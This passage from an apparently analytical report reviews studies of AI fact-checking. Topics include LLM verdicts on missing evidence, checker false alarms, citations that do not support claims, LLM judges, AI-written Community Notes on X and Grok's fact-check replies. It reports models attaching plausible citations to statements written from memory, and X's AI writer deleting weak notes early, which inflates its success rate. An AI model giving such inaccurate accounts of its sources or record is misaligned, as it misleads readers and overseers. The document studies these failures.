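Usmanova and colleagues found that the distinction between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" was unclear in all four collections. If the minister's claim is about the whole country and the search finds a table showing that burglaries rose in one region, one annotator might label the claim "refuted" and another "not enough evidence". About 30 per cent of the errors that the researchers sampled from the Wikipedia climate collection involved the "not enough evidence" label.

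Some of these were probably not system errors. Two LLMs reviewed 40 verdicts marked wrong from across the collections, and both considered the reference label mistaken or debatable in 38 per cent of them. The reviewers agreed on only 72 per cent of the cases, so this figure is rough too. Usmanova and colleagues advise against reading much into differences of less than five points between systems.

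*Turkish Multimodal Video Fact-Checking* (Açıl, November 2026) shows in more detail how a system can misread missing evidence. Açıl tested a system on 358 articles by the Turkish fact-checking organisation Teyit, 124 about true claims and 234 about false ones. One model writes a paragraph describing each video from eight frames, and another transcribes the sound. No later step uses the video itself. A consistency check compares the description with the claim, the system searches the web in up to three rounds, and a small Qwen model then answers "true" or "false".

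One false claim presented a video of a crocodile in a flooded area as current. Nothing in the footage showed when it was filmed, so the consistency check found no conflict. The search correctly dated the flood to 2019, but the model ignored the date and answered "true", on the grounds that the video "does not actively contradict the claim".

Another claim, that a railway line in China passes through a building, was true. The description mentioned no train, and the consistency check treated this as a contradiction. The search confirmed that the station exists, but the model answered "false" because it had no evidence of a train.

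The error rates followed the same pattern:

- When the check reported that video and claim were consistent, the system wrongly accepted 46.4 per cent of the false claims.
- When it reported a contradiction, the system wrongly accepted only 11.9 per cent of the false claims.
- But it also wrongly rejected 61.0 per cent of the true claims for which the check had reported a contradiction.

Açıl does not give the number of claims behind each percentage, so the decimals suggest more precision than the data may support. Overall, the system accepted 51 false claims and rejected about 60 of the 124 true ones. In all 51 cases, it had found an answer to at least one of its own questions, so Açıl concludes that the problem was interpretation, not retrieval. The crocodile case fits that conclusion, but retrieval could still have failed in other cases, because an answer to one question does not always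 settle a claim.

The prompt already included a warning that missing evidence was not a contradiction, but this was not enough to stop the model from treating it as one. With the consistency check removed, the system accepted 71 per cent of true claims, up from 52 per cent. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the system also accepted more false claims.

Two of the cautious choices would have helped here. The system had to answer "true" or "false" even when the evidence didn't address the claim, and abstaining would have been better in those cases. For the crocodile footage, a narrow statement would have worked even better, since saying only that the footage was online in August 2019 would have corrected the claim.

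Models can also reach verdicts that depend little on the evidence. Açıl trained the same Qwen model on fact-checked Turkish claims and had it give verdicts without searching. It was right on 76.0 per cent of claims when given the title, description and transcript of the video, and on 74.9 per cent when given only the claim. It had apparently learned how true and false claims in this collection tend to be worded. In Usmanova and colleagues' tests, the larger Llama model labelled more than 85 per cent of the Wikipedia climate claims as refuted, although fewer than 20 per cent were. Requiring a source makes such guesses easier to spot, but only if somebody checks that the source supports the verdict.

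### Why unsupported does not mean wrong

The medical test, published in September 2026, also measured false alarms. Farrow and colleagues ran the checker on the original passages as well as on the versions with planted errors. The checker searched Google for each claim, and GPT-4.1 decided whether the results supported it.

| Planted error | Answers | Extracted as a claim | Flagged, of those extracted | Original passages flagged |
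|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dosage | 36 | 88.9% | 93.8% | 55.6% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 36 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Invented study or statistic | 35 | 100% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 35 | 94.3% | 84.8% | 40.0% |
| All 11 types | 380 | 88.7% | 87.5% | 55.3% |

The checker extracted 32 of the 36 planted dosage errors and flagged 30 of those, but it also marked 20 of the 36 original passages as unsupported. A checker that flags more than half of the originals would flag many planted errors by chance, so the difference between the rates at which it flags planted errors and originals is more informative than the detection rate alone. For threshold errors, that difference was only about 20 percentage points.

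"Unsupported" means that the search results did not back the claim. The claim may be wrong, but the search may also have missed the right page, or the support may be spread over two pages. Advice for one patient can be sound even if no website gives it in those words. The originals may also have contained real mistakes, because another LLM wrote them and nobody verified them. The true false-alarm rate could therefore be well below 55 per cent. If it were close to 55 per cent, most flags would be false alarms in any text where errors are rare.

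False alarms occur even when no search is involved. In *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026), models received a source document and a text based on it, and had to name the type of error in the text or say that there was none. GPT-5 recognised only 41 per cent of the correct texts as error-free, while the older GPT-4o recognised 85 per cent. A newer model is therefore not always safer for this task.

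GPT-5 chose the right answer 49 per cent of the time, averaged over the six error types and the error-free texts. It did worst when Bai and colleagues had reversed the order or cause of two events, naming that error correctly in 17 per cent of cases. For example, a text might say that burglaries fell because a town hired more police, when the source says that the town hired them after burglaries fell. GPT-5 may have detected some of these errors but chosen the wrong name, whereas any error it names in a correct text is a false alarm.

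A cautious checker could abstain when it finds no support for a claim, and call the claim false only if a source contradicts it. This would prevent many false alarms, but it would also miss most invented studies, since hardly anyone publishes a statement that a study does not exist. Invented studies were the errors that the medical checker caught most reliably. For these, reporting "we could not find this study" is better than abstaining or answering "false", and a person can then look for the study or ask the author for a copy.

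### Citations that do not support the claim

A system can give a correct verdict and still cite a page that does not support it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (*Cited but Not Verified*, 2026) asked 14 LLMs to research 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. A program then opened each cited page, and an LLM judged whether it was on topic and whether it supported the claim.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
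|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of these models have since had successors, but the results are a strong argument against relying only on a test of links. The lowest figures may be somewhat too low, because a citation at the end of a passage was counted for every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to cover. A 280-character note also offers fewer opportunities for such mistakes than a long report.

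When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts from different pages when they have read too many. This complicates the case for better retrieval, because a system that searches longer may find the page it needs but cite another that doesn't support the claim.

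Scientific citations have similar problems. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests LLMs on unsolved biomedical questions, examined 3,342 citations that DeepSeek-V4 made to real papers. One LLM judge found that 41 per cent of the papers fully supported the claim, 46 per cent partly supported it and 13 per cent did not support it. A second judge put the unsupported share at 8 per cent. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in a paper.

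*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which about 30 per cent of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search were not supported by their sources. It also describes more recent work on the cause, which found that whether a model attaches a citation is separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage. The model may have written the sentence from memory and added a plausible link.

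Requiring a citation therefore makes this error possible to find, but a person or program still has to open the page and compare it with the claim. Checking first that the link works is useful because tools that compare content need a page to read. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), such tools fail silently if the model has invented the address. But a link check can report a genuine page as dead if the site blocks bots.

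### Misleading pages and weaker languages

A page can support a verdict and still be wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* describes a test of 190 claims, each paired with correct evidence in English, German, Greek and Romanian. Misleading edits to the evidence reduced a small Llama model's accuracy in English from 80 to 17 per cent. Random guessing would probably have done better, so the model must often have followed the altered evidence.

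Web pages can mislead a system in the same way, whether their false information is a mistake or was planted. Requiring citations gives little protection, because the cited page does support the wrong verdict. It helps more to check who published the page, look for an independent second source, and have an editor who knows which sites to distrust.

The losses were larger in languages with less training data. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English recovered much but not all of the difference.

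The language of a claim affects a model's accuracy even when the model is given no documents. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, gave eight open models the same 1,500 claims in eight languages and asked for a verdict from memory. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random true claim above a random false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every model did best in English. The smallest, Llama-3B, scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic. On average, models misjudged 15.7 per cent of the claims in another language that they judged correctly in English.

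Part of the problem lay in how the models expressed what they had learned. A simple classifier using Llama-3B's internal activations separated true from false Arabic claims with a score of 0.871, far better than the model's own answers. Ahmad and colleagues raised the model's own score to 0.841 by adjusting those activations to resemble the ones for English. The gap was widest in the smallest models, so it may be even narrower in today's best models, which the study did not test.

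An abstention threshold that works in English may let through many more errors in Arabic. A developer can guard against this by setting a separate threshold for each language, using claims in that language. Human reviewers also need to be able to read the language of the claim and its sources.

### Automated judges of factuality

Many measurements of citation support and other errors depend on LLM judges, which also make mistakes. *Can We Trust the Judges?* by Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tests such judges on texts with a known amount of error. The researchers took 100 questions with reference answers and wrote five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. In an answer about American independence, they first changed the date from 4 July to 5 August 1776, and in the worst version they wrote that the colonies broke away from Spain.

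A good judge should lower its score with each increase in error, so the correlation between error and score should be close to −1. When Llama 3.3 70B compared a whole answer with the reference and scored it, the correlation was −0.74. When the same model only split the answer into claims and a small classifier compared them with the reference, it was −0.83. Another step-by-step method, which used GPT-4o-mini, had the best result, −0.87.

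Splitting worked well here partly because Gharsallah and colleagues had a complete reference answer for every question, so the judge did not have to search, and a claim missing from the reference was usually wrong. A fact-checker working from the open web has neither advantage. The models tested are also fairly old, and newer ones may be better at scoring a whole answer.

An AI judge that scores answers against a checklist can miss errors. Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score medical answers against criteria written by doctors, before and after planting an error in each answer. On the HealthBench collection, the score stayed the same in 58 per cent of cases. With dosage errors, it stayed the same in about 69 per cent and rose in 12 per cent. In 72 per cent of the dosage cases, no question-specific criterion mentioned the changed fact, so nothing specifically directed the judge to check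 it.

Adding a criterion for each type of error helped with some types. GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, then detected 91 per cent of the invented studies without searching the web. But when the researchers replaced 30 of the invented studies with real ones published after 2024, it labelled 29 of them fabricated, sometimes because it treated 2026 as still in the future. It also rejected 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024. A test with only invented studies would have missed these false positives.

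Judges can also be too lenient. In the multilingual test with altered evidence, an LLM's scores for the quality of the models' reasoning fell more slowly than the accuracy of their verdicts. People should therefore recheck a sample of an automated judge's decisions, including passages it accepted, because a sample of flagged passages alone would reveal false alarms but none of the errors the judge missed.

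## Field data: AI-written notes on X

X releases the notes and ratings from Community Notes, along with the code that selects which notes to show. Researchers can therefore compare how users rate AI-written and human-written notes on the same live posts, although these ratings measure approval rather than accuracy.

### How X decides which notes to show

Contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The bridging algorithm then looks for the pattern behind the ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives its main formula:

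predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all these quantities by finding the values that best fit the ratings, which cover about three million notes and 1.5 million raters. It uses no data on anyone's politics, but the viewpoint scores closely follow political leaning, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right. X shows a note only if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets a few other conditions.

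Suppose that half of a note's raters have a viewpoint of −0.8 and half have +0.8, and that both groups usually give notes 0.4. If the first group rates the note 1 and the second rates it 0, the formula fits these ratings exactly with a note helpfulness of 0.1 and a note viewpoint of −0.625, so the note fails both tests. Its scores would be the same if the first group made up four fifths of the raters, even though 80 per cent of its ratings would then be "helpful". If both groups gave the note 0.9 on average, its helpfulness would be 0.5 and its viewpoint zero, and it could pass.

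These figures leave out a penalty that lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works like adding nine ratings of zero helpfulness. The second note in the example would need about 36 ratings for its score to rise from near zero to 0.40. The penalty stops a handful of friends from getting a note published, but it also holds back good notes on posts that few raters see. Since late 2025, X has run a second scoring model that lets it publish notes with fewer ratings.

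Under the formula, a rating moves a note towards the threshold only if it is at least 0.40 higher than the algorithm predicted for that rater. As a side effect, a "helpful" rating from someone who rates nearly every note helpful can move a note further from publication.

X recalculates the scores every hour. When a note passes, X briefly delays showing it in case more ratings change the result. It locks each note's status after two weeks.

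A helpful note is therefore one that people on both sides liked more than they usually like notes. Some raters will have checked the note against its source, but others may have gone by how convincing it sounded. The algorithm cannot distinguish between these two kinds of rating. Most notes never get a verdict. In *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd*, an analysis written with the staff of Indicator, DiResta (2026) reports that 88 per cent are stuck waiting for more ratings, a share that has barely changed in three years.

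### How raters judged AI and human notes

The outside system that Li and Bakker built published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts. Li and Bakker compared the two sets using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people, whom they sorted by viewpoint score. Raters can see which notes an AI wrote, so their opinions of AI may have affected their ratings.

| Raters | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | AI notes: not helpful | Human notes: not helpful |
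|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all preferred AI notes to human notes on average, but the preference on the right was weak. After adjusting for differences between individual raters and notes, Li and Bakker found that neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only 0.01 higher. When the analysis used exact viewpoint scores, the advantage disappeared at about +0.55 on the right and −1.0 on the left, and raters further right than +0.55 preferred human notes. This matters for publication because the bridging algorithm depends on approval from both sides.

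The preference also looks smaller when the same person rated both kinds of note on a post. Li and Bakker found 21,978 such comparisons. The person gave both notes the same rating in 71.0 per cent of them, rated the AI note higher in 15.8 per cent and rated the human note higher in 13.2 per cent.

Because notes on the same post may reach different audiences, Li and Bakker also reran X's algorithm using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for human notes. The algorithm would have published 2.4 per cent of the AI notes and 1.9 per cent of the human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are low because the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings, and this check discarded most of the ratings.

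One result slightly favours human notes. When Li and Bakker compared the scores that notes had received from all their raters, the AI note beat the human one in 52 per cent of pairs. But some posts had many pairs, and with every post counted equally, the AI note won 46 per cent of the time, which is close enough to half that it could be a tie. Overall, raters probably like these AI notes a little more than human ones, and dislike them clearly less often.

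The AI's advantage was largest on health and on conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find. It was close to zero on AI-generated images and video, which the system had no special tools to detect.

### What raters praised and criticised

Raters can also tick reasons for their rating. Those who found a note helpful or somewhat helpful can tick its good points, and those who found it somewhat helpful or not helpful can tick its faults. These are the shares for posts that had both kinds of note:

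| Reason ticked | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |

Two of the cautious design choices, flat language and cited sources, seem to have worked in that raters noticed them. They did not make dissatisfied raters less likely to mark a note "incorrect". The difference between 24.0 and 22.6 per cent is small enough to be chance. Neither figure measures how many notes contained errors, since only dissatisfied raters could tick that box and nobody checked whether they were right. AI notes had fewer dissatisfied raters, so "incorrect" probably came up in a smaller share of all their ratings.

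Among the complaints that set the AI notes apart, the most common was that the post needed no note. Li and Bakker found that this often happened when the system treated a joke, satire or an opinion as a factual claim. Its instructions included a warning about this, but it still misjudged some posts. Better evidence would not fix these errors, because even an accurate note is unnecessary if it corrects something nobody believed.

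The AI and human contributors cited different sources. The AI linked to Reuters in 7.7 per cent of its notes, compared with 1.6 per cent of human notes, and to other posts on X in 4.2 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent. The news outlets it cited also had slightly better marks for factual reporting from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades publishers, at 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 5 compared with 3.21 for those cited by humans. However, only 58 per cent of the AI's links and 38 per cent of the human ones led to graded sites. A post on X may also be the best source for a note if it contains the original, unedited video.

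None of this shows how many of the notes were accurate. Li and Bakker did not have experts check the notes against the evidence, and neither did Miller and colleagues in their evaluation of X's own writer. The 2024 audit of vaccine notes used expert judgement, but it covered only notes by people, on a subject with plenty of good sources. A publisher's good reputation is also weak evidence that a cited source supports the note. To measure accuracy directly, reviewers would have to check every statement in a random sample of AI and human notes against its source, without knowing which notes were written by AI.

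Such a sample should include notes that X never showed to the public. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note from 2025 that was wrong about a video of a No Kings protest. A screenshot of the note spread before raters had finished evaluating it, amid accusations that the broadcaster MSNBC had manipulated the footage. Human approval prevents X from publishing a wrong draft under a post, but it doesn't stop contributors from sharing the draft.

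### Why two studies give opposite results

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, published by the American think tank R Street Institute in June 2026, seems to contradict Li and Bakker. It covers 31,464 notes that 24 AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 18.0 per cent reached helpful status, compared with 8.9 per cent of human notes. In Li and Bakker's data, the rates were 13.07 per cent for the AI and 18.02 per cent for people.

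The human rates differ mainly because they cover different posts. R Street appears to have counted human notes on any post. Many of those posts have small audiences, so their notes never collect enough ratings. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts where their system had also written one. X offers AI writers a post only after users have asked for a note on it, so these posts tend to have more viewers and more people who want a correction. Comparing all AI notes with all human notes therefore makes the AI look better than it is.

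Comparing notes on the same posts favours people instead, because they can write a note as soon as a post appears, while an AI writer has to wait for requests. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came before the AI one. Earlier notes are visible for longer and displayed more prominently, so the human notes had a median of 51 ratings and the AI notes 22. Because the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings, a lack of ratings alone can keep a well-liked note from being published.

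Li and Bakker tried to correct for this in two ways. They first left out notes with few ratings, then compared only notes that people and the AI had written at about the same time.

| Notes included | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% |
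| Written within 60 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Written within 30 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 20.7% |

Most of the gap disappears, which suggests that timing and exposure caused it. Neither correction is perfect. A note may have many ratings partly because it is good, so dropping notes with few ratings could remove more weak notes from one group than from the other. The time-matched comparisons avoid that problem but are small, and the 60-minute one includes only 190 of the AI notes (12 per cent).

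The AI rates of 18.0 and 13.07 per cent also come from different writers. Li and Bakker tested one system, while R Street pooled every active account, and some of those accounts probably chose their posts more selectively.

The studies agree that AI notes succeed more often than human notes once undecided notes are excluded. R Street puts the success rate among notes that reach a verdict at 88.8 per cent for AI notes and 68.5 per cent for human ones. The same calculation on Li and Bakker's figures gives about 92 and 81 per cent. A writer can raise its rate on this measure by deleting failing notes before raters reject them. The measure also leaves out most notes. R Street's percentages imply that about 80 per cent of AI notes and 87 per cent of human notes had no verdict.

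### The platform as the main writer

AI accounts wrote 7.4 per cent of all notes in the seven months that R Street examined. By June 2026, X's own Community Writer alone was writing 41 per cent of notes. Miller and colleagues report that it wrote 52 per cent of that month's helpful notes, and that those notes received 55 per cent of all views of helpful notes.

It did this with 22 per cent of the ratings, so each of its helpful notes took about a quarter as many ratings as one from any other source. Part of the saving comes from choosing posts and drafts that raters are likely to approve of, and part from deleting weak notes early. Early deletion saves volunteers' time but doesn't show whether the deleted notes were wrong.

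The Community Writer is also fast. On posts where it and another writer both wrote a note, its note came first 60 per cent of the time, excluding notes it deleted. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42 per cent had no proposed note from a person and 30 per cent had none from an AI. Miller and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of writer complement each other, and that people saw the AI's note, found it good enough and didn't write their own. That may be right, but the data would look the same if the AI had posted before people who would have written an equally good note an hour later. People who stop writing notes might be hard to win back.

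The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025, when X admitted the first AI writer, and September 2026. X's second scoring model, which publishes notes with fewer ratings, also started in that period and may account for some of the increase.

Outsiders learned only in the autumn of 2026 that X itself ran the accounts behind most published notes. DiResta and Indicator found that the six accounts of X's Community Writer wrote more than 90 per cent of AI notes in September and 55 per cent of all helpful notes. X had set up Community Notes so that users, not the company, would decide what counts as misleading. DiResta and Indicator argue that X has taken back much of that power.

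Raters can only choose among the notes that are proposed. If one system proposes most of the notes that succeed, its choice of posts largely determines which false claims get corrected, and any mistake it tends to make can recur across thousands of posts. This is so even though, as the company correctly points out, its AI writer follows the same rules as everyone else's and people still decide which notes appear.

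The equal rules also leave X with large advantages. Its engineers can use Grok and search X's posts without paying, while outsiders have to pay for both. The Community Writer drafted notes for about 240,000 posts in June to get about 3,600 helpful ones, and few volunteers could afford that. The daily quota does little to limit the Community Writer either, because it applies to each account. The system submitted about 1,400 notes a day in June, nearly three times the maximum for a single account.

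The system's notes may be no better than those of its rivals. Miller and colleagues found that it had the highest rate of helpful notes, but they counted only notes that had at least ten ratings or a settled outcome. Counting all notes, including deleted ones, DiResta and Indicator put its rate at about 9 per cent, which is similar to the rates of other leading bots and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their system with all other AI writers as a group, without adjusting for cost or the feeds each one used.

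### False claims that get no note

We can learn little from the helpful notes about the false posts that never received one. In October 2026, NewsGuard, an organisation that rates the credibility of news sites, looked for notes on posts that spread false claims about the coming US midterm elections. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), NewsGuard reported that 93.1 per cent of what it examined had none. At least four of the false posts came from X's owner, Elon Musk, and none of those had a note.

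NewsGuard's figure of 93.1 per cent is the share of posts without notes, although its summary describes it as a share of false claims. Only 13 of the posts had notes, which implies a sample of about 188. The share is lower when counted by claim. *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the posts spreading 23 of the 27 false claims had no notes, so at least some posts about the other four had them.

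EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out that the news agency report most outlets relied on did not explain how NewsGuard chose the posts or when it checked them. If NewsGuard looked for the most prominent falsehoods, its sample may include unusually many bitterly disputed ones. Some posts may also have received a note after the check. The result is good evidence that most of the election falsehoods on NewsGuard's list went uncorrected on X at the time, but it does not measure how Community Notes performs in general.

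The 93 per cent figure also doesn't show whether AI writers have made coverage better or worse. In a similar exercise before the 2024 election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 209 of 283 misleading posts (74 per cent) displayed no accurate note (Fortune, 2024). The two organisations chose their posts separately, so the rise from 74 to 93 per cent could come entirely from which posts they chose.

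Even where notes appear, they may be skewed towards easy subjects. When Indicator sampled posts around the 2024 election, the posts with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, which are simple to check and fairly uncontroversial. Another 41 notes were on spam about X changing its like button to a ballot box. An AI writer whose quota depends on helpful ratings has the same incentive to choose easy subjects.

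*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a note writer for election claims. The bot watches for requests about US elections, looks for evidence and uses several models to select posts, draft notes and check each other's work. DiResta approves every note before raters see it.

Finding the evidence was harder than expected. The best source for a claim about polling hours or voter ID is usually a state or county website, but many of these sites block automated visitors. Officials also answer rumours on Facebook or X, where the bot often can't read their replies. It then can't use the information until a reporter or fact-checker repeats it on a page the bot can open. For such a claim, a verdict of "not enough evidence" may mean only that the bot couldn't access the pages containing the evidence.

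Fresh rumours are different because somebody who knows what happened has to explain them. The bot could not investigate a video that seemed to show an election worker destroying ballots, and on election day the people who could explain it are busy running the election. A check of the station rumour would also have to wait for a statement from the operator, and might have to wait longer if the operator's website blocked bots.

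Good evidence doesn't guarantee that a note will be published either. During the 2026 election for mayor of Los Angeles, an influencer took screenshots of the Associated Press's results page while it was updating and presented the changing numbers as fraud. One post claiming that the count was impossible had 4.6 million views. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement all disputed the allegations, and fact-checkers quickly published articles. People and AI writers proposed more than 50 notes. DiResta explains in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that none of them was published because the raters didn't agree, not because there were too few ratings.

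More AI writers would not have helped in that case. The bridging algorithm withholds a note when one side rejects it, whether the note is biased or that side is mistaken. This rule may help people trust the notes that appear, but it makes the programme weakest on claims that a large political group wants to believe.

### Publishing by precedent

A lack of ratings is easier to deal with than disagreement, and Laprevotte proposes a way to publish well-liked notes that have too few ratings. Laprevotte recalculated the scores of 529,847 undecided notes that met every condition except the helpfulness threshold. About a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Most of these had stopped receiving ratings. Among the older ones, 69 per cent received none from qualified raters after the third day.

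Under the proposed rule, X would compare a note's ratings with those of notes it has already published. The comparison uses four measures for each side of the political divide: how strongly raters supported the note, how strongly they opposed it, how many rated it, and how many of those had strongly partisan viewpoints. X would then publish a note if it met all of these conditions:

1. It does at least as well on all eight measures as at least five notes that X has published before.
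2. No note that raters rejected did as well or better on all eight.
3. Its total support equals roughly eight typical ratings or more.
4. It would still pass if one more person opposed it as strongly as the rule allows.

"Precedent" here means only that X has published notes with equal or weaker support before. Those notes can be about any subject, so five notes about football transfers with matching ratings would be enough precedent for a note on the minister's burglary claim. The rule doesn't depend on what a note says or whether its source supports it.

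Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, replaying the ratings in the order they arrived. The rule would have published 105,019 notes, compared with the 91,670 that X published. The two lists shared 69,074 notes, which the rule would have published a median of 0.9 hours sooner. If X kept its current system and added the rule, it would publish 39 per cent more notes.

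The 35,945 extra notes seem to be slightly worse than what X publishes now. Laprevotte judged them by ratings from people X had shown notes at random, because contributors who come across a note under a post may already have strong views about the subject. Of these ratings, 85.8 per cent were favourable for the extra notes, compared with 90.8 per cent for all of X's published notes. The extra notes did about as well as the notes that X published but the rule would have rejected (86.5 per cent).

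Some of that loss in quality comes from publishing notes earlier. Of the extra notes that the rule would have published before X fixed their status, 34 per cent no longer met the conditions when X fixed it. X could keep checking the extra notes and withdraw those that failed, though readers would already have seen them for a while. That would leave 22,351 extra notes, with 91.0 per cent of ratings favourable.

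The rule would also make it harder for manipulators to block notes but easier to promote them. In Laprevotte's simulations, a single established account could block 24.4 per cent of the notes it targeted under the current algorithm, but only 5.6 per cent with the new rule. Five accounts working together could promote 4.0 per cent of the notes they targeted under the current algorithm and 17.7 per cent with the new rule. That would be a worrying trade-off for a fact-checking system, because an undeserved note shows readers a statement with the programme's approval, while blocking a note leaves the post as it was.

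A replay also can't show how people would react to notes that X never published. Once a note appears under a post, more people see it and their ratings may differ from the early ones. The rule probably wouldn't have helped the notes on the Los Angeles count much, since it too requires support from both sides and limits opposition from each.

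## Field data: chatbots asked to check claims

On X, someone who doubts a post about an explosion at the central station can reply "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer from X's chatbot about a minute later. Nobody approves the answer first. A Community Note on the same post would need approval from raters who usually disagree with each other, which often takes hours. People also ask ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots such questions in private.

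### What people ask Grok

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, just after X let users tag it in a thread. A language model sorted the requests by purpose. About 37 per cent were for general information, such as who is in a picture, and 18 per cent asked Grok to verify something. A further 12.5 per cent asked for its opinion or help with an argument, and 10 per cent were jokes. Four in five requests were replies to an existing post, so people mostly turn to Grok in reaction to something they have just read. More than three quarters of the users appear only once in the sample, but a random sample could easily include just one request from a regular user.

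Grok's replies usually reach few people beyond the person who asked, so a wrong reply does less public damage than a wrong note under a popular post. For the same reason, a correct reply does little to inform the other people who saw the claim.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted English-language fact-check requests to Grok and to Perplexity's bot. The latest version of the paper, as summarised by Wack and Warren (2026) in *Fact-check?*, reports 1,555,275 requests between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were more often Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats.

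Grok may be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who projected the programme's earlier trend forward and compared it with what happened after Grok's launch. Over three months, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. Something else could have caused the drop, since the programme was already declining slowly. Bobek and colleagues found that whether users had asked Grok about a post did not predict whether the post would later get a correction. Both findings could be right if volunteers write fewer notes overall but don't avoid the posts that Grok has answered questions about.

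### Agreement with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. In the latest version, Grok-3 gave the same rating as a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time.

Grok-3 disagreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker would. The 58 per cent figure is not its accuracy rate, because many posts had no agreed answer to compare its verdicts with. Grok-3's disagreements may also have been more serious than those between fact-checkers, because a bot calling a false post true counts the same as two fact-checkers choosing "false" and "uncertain".

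A system could also do better than 59.3 per cent. If all three people rated every post, a system that always gave the majority's rating would match an individual fact-checker between 73 and 80 per cent of the time.

The near-tie is also fragile. In a version from February 2026, which used only 100 posts, the bot was clearly behind, at 54.5 per cent against 64.0. There, the Grok models that developers access directly came closer to the fact-checkers than the public bot did, so how X runs the bot may matter as well as the model. Grok-3 is also out of date. X's Community Writer was using Grok 4.20 by June 2026, and the agreement rate for Grok-3 is weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

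### An answer within a minute

Wack and Warren studied more recent answers. They took a 10 per cent random sample of replies on X from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", which gave 47,899 queries. After dropping deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, they had 36,675 queries about 29,294 posts. They recovered Grok's answers to 30,390 of those queries.

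Grok rarely declined to judge a post. Of the 24,439 posts it answered, it judged 40.0 per cent true and 37.9 per cent false, gave a mixed answer on 20.0 per cent and declined to judge 2.1 per cent. The last figure is probably too low, because the LLM that sorted the answers, Claude Haiku 4.5, found only one refusal in a test set of 100, where two human coders found seven and six. Even 7 per cent would be much lower than the 36 per cent of posts for which Li and Bakker's note writer wrote nothing, mostly because it classed a note as unnecessary.

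The median answer came 59 seconds after the question. Among posts that eventually displayed a Community Note, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. For the station rumour, 59 seconds would be long before the operator had said anything, so a careful answer could only be that nobody had confirmed the explosion.

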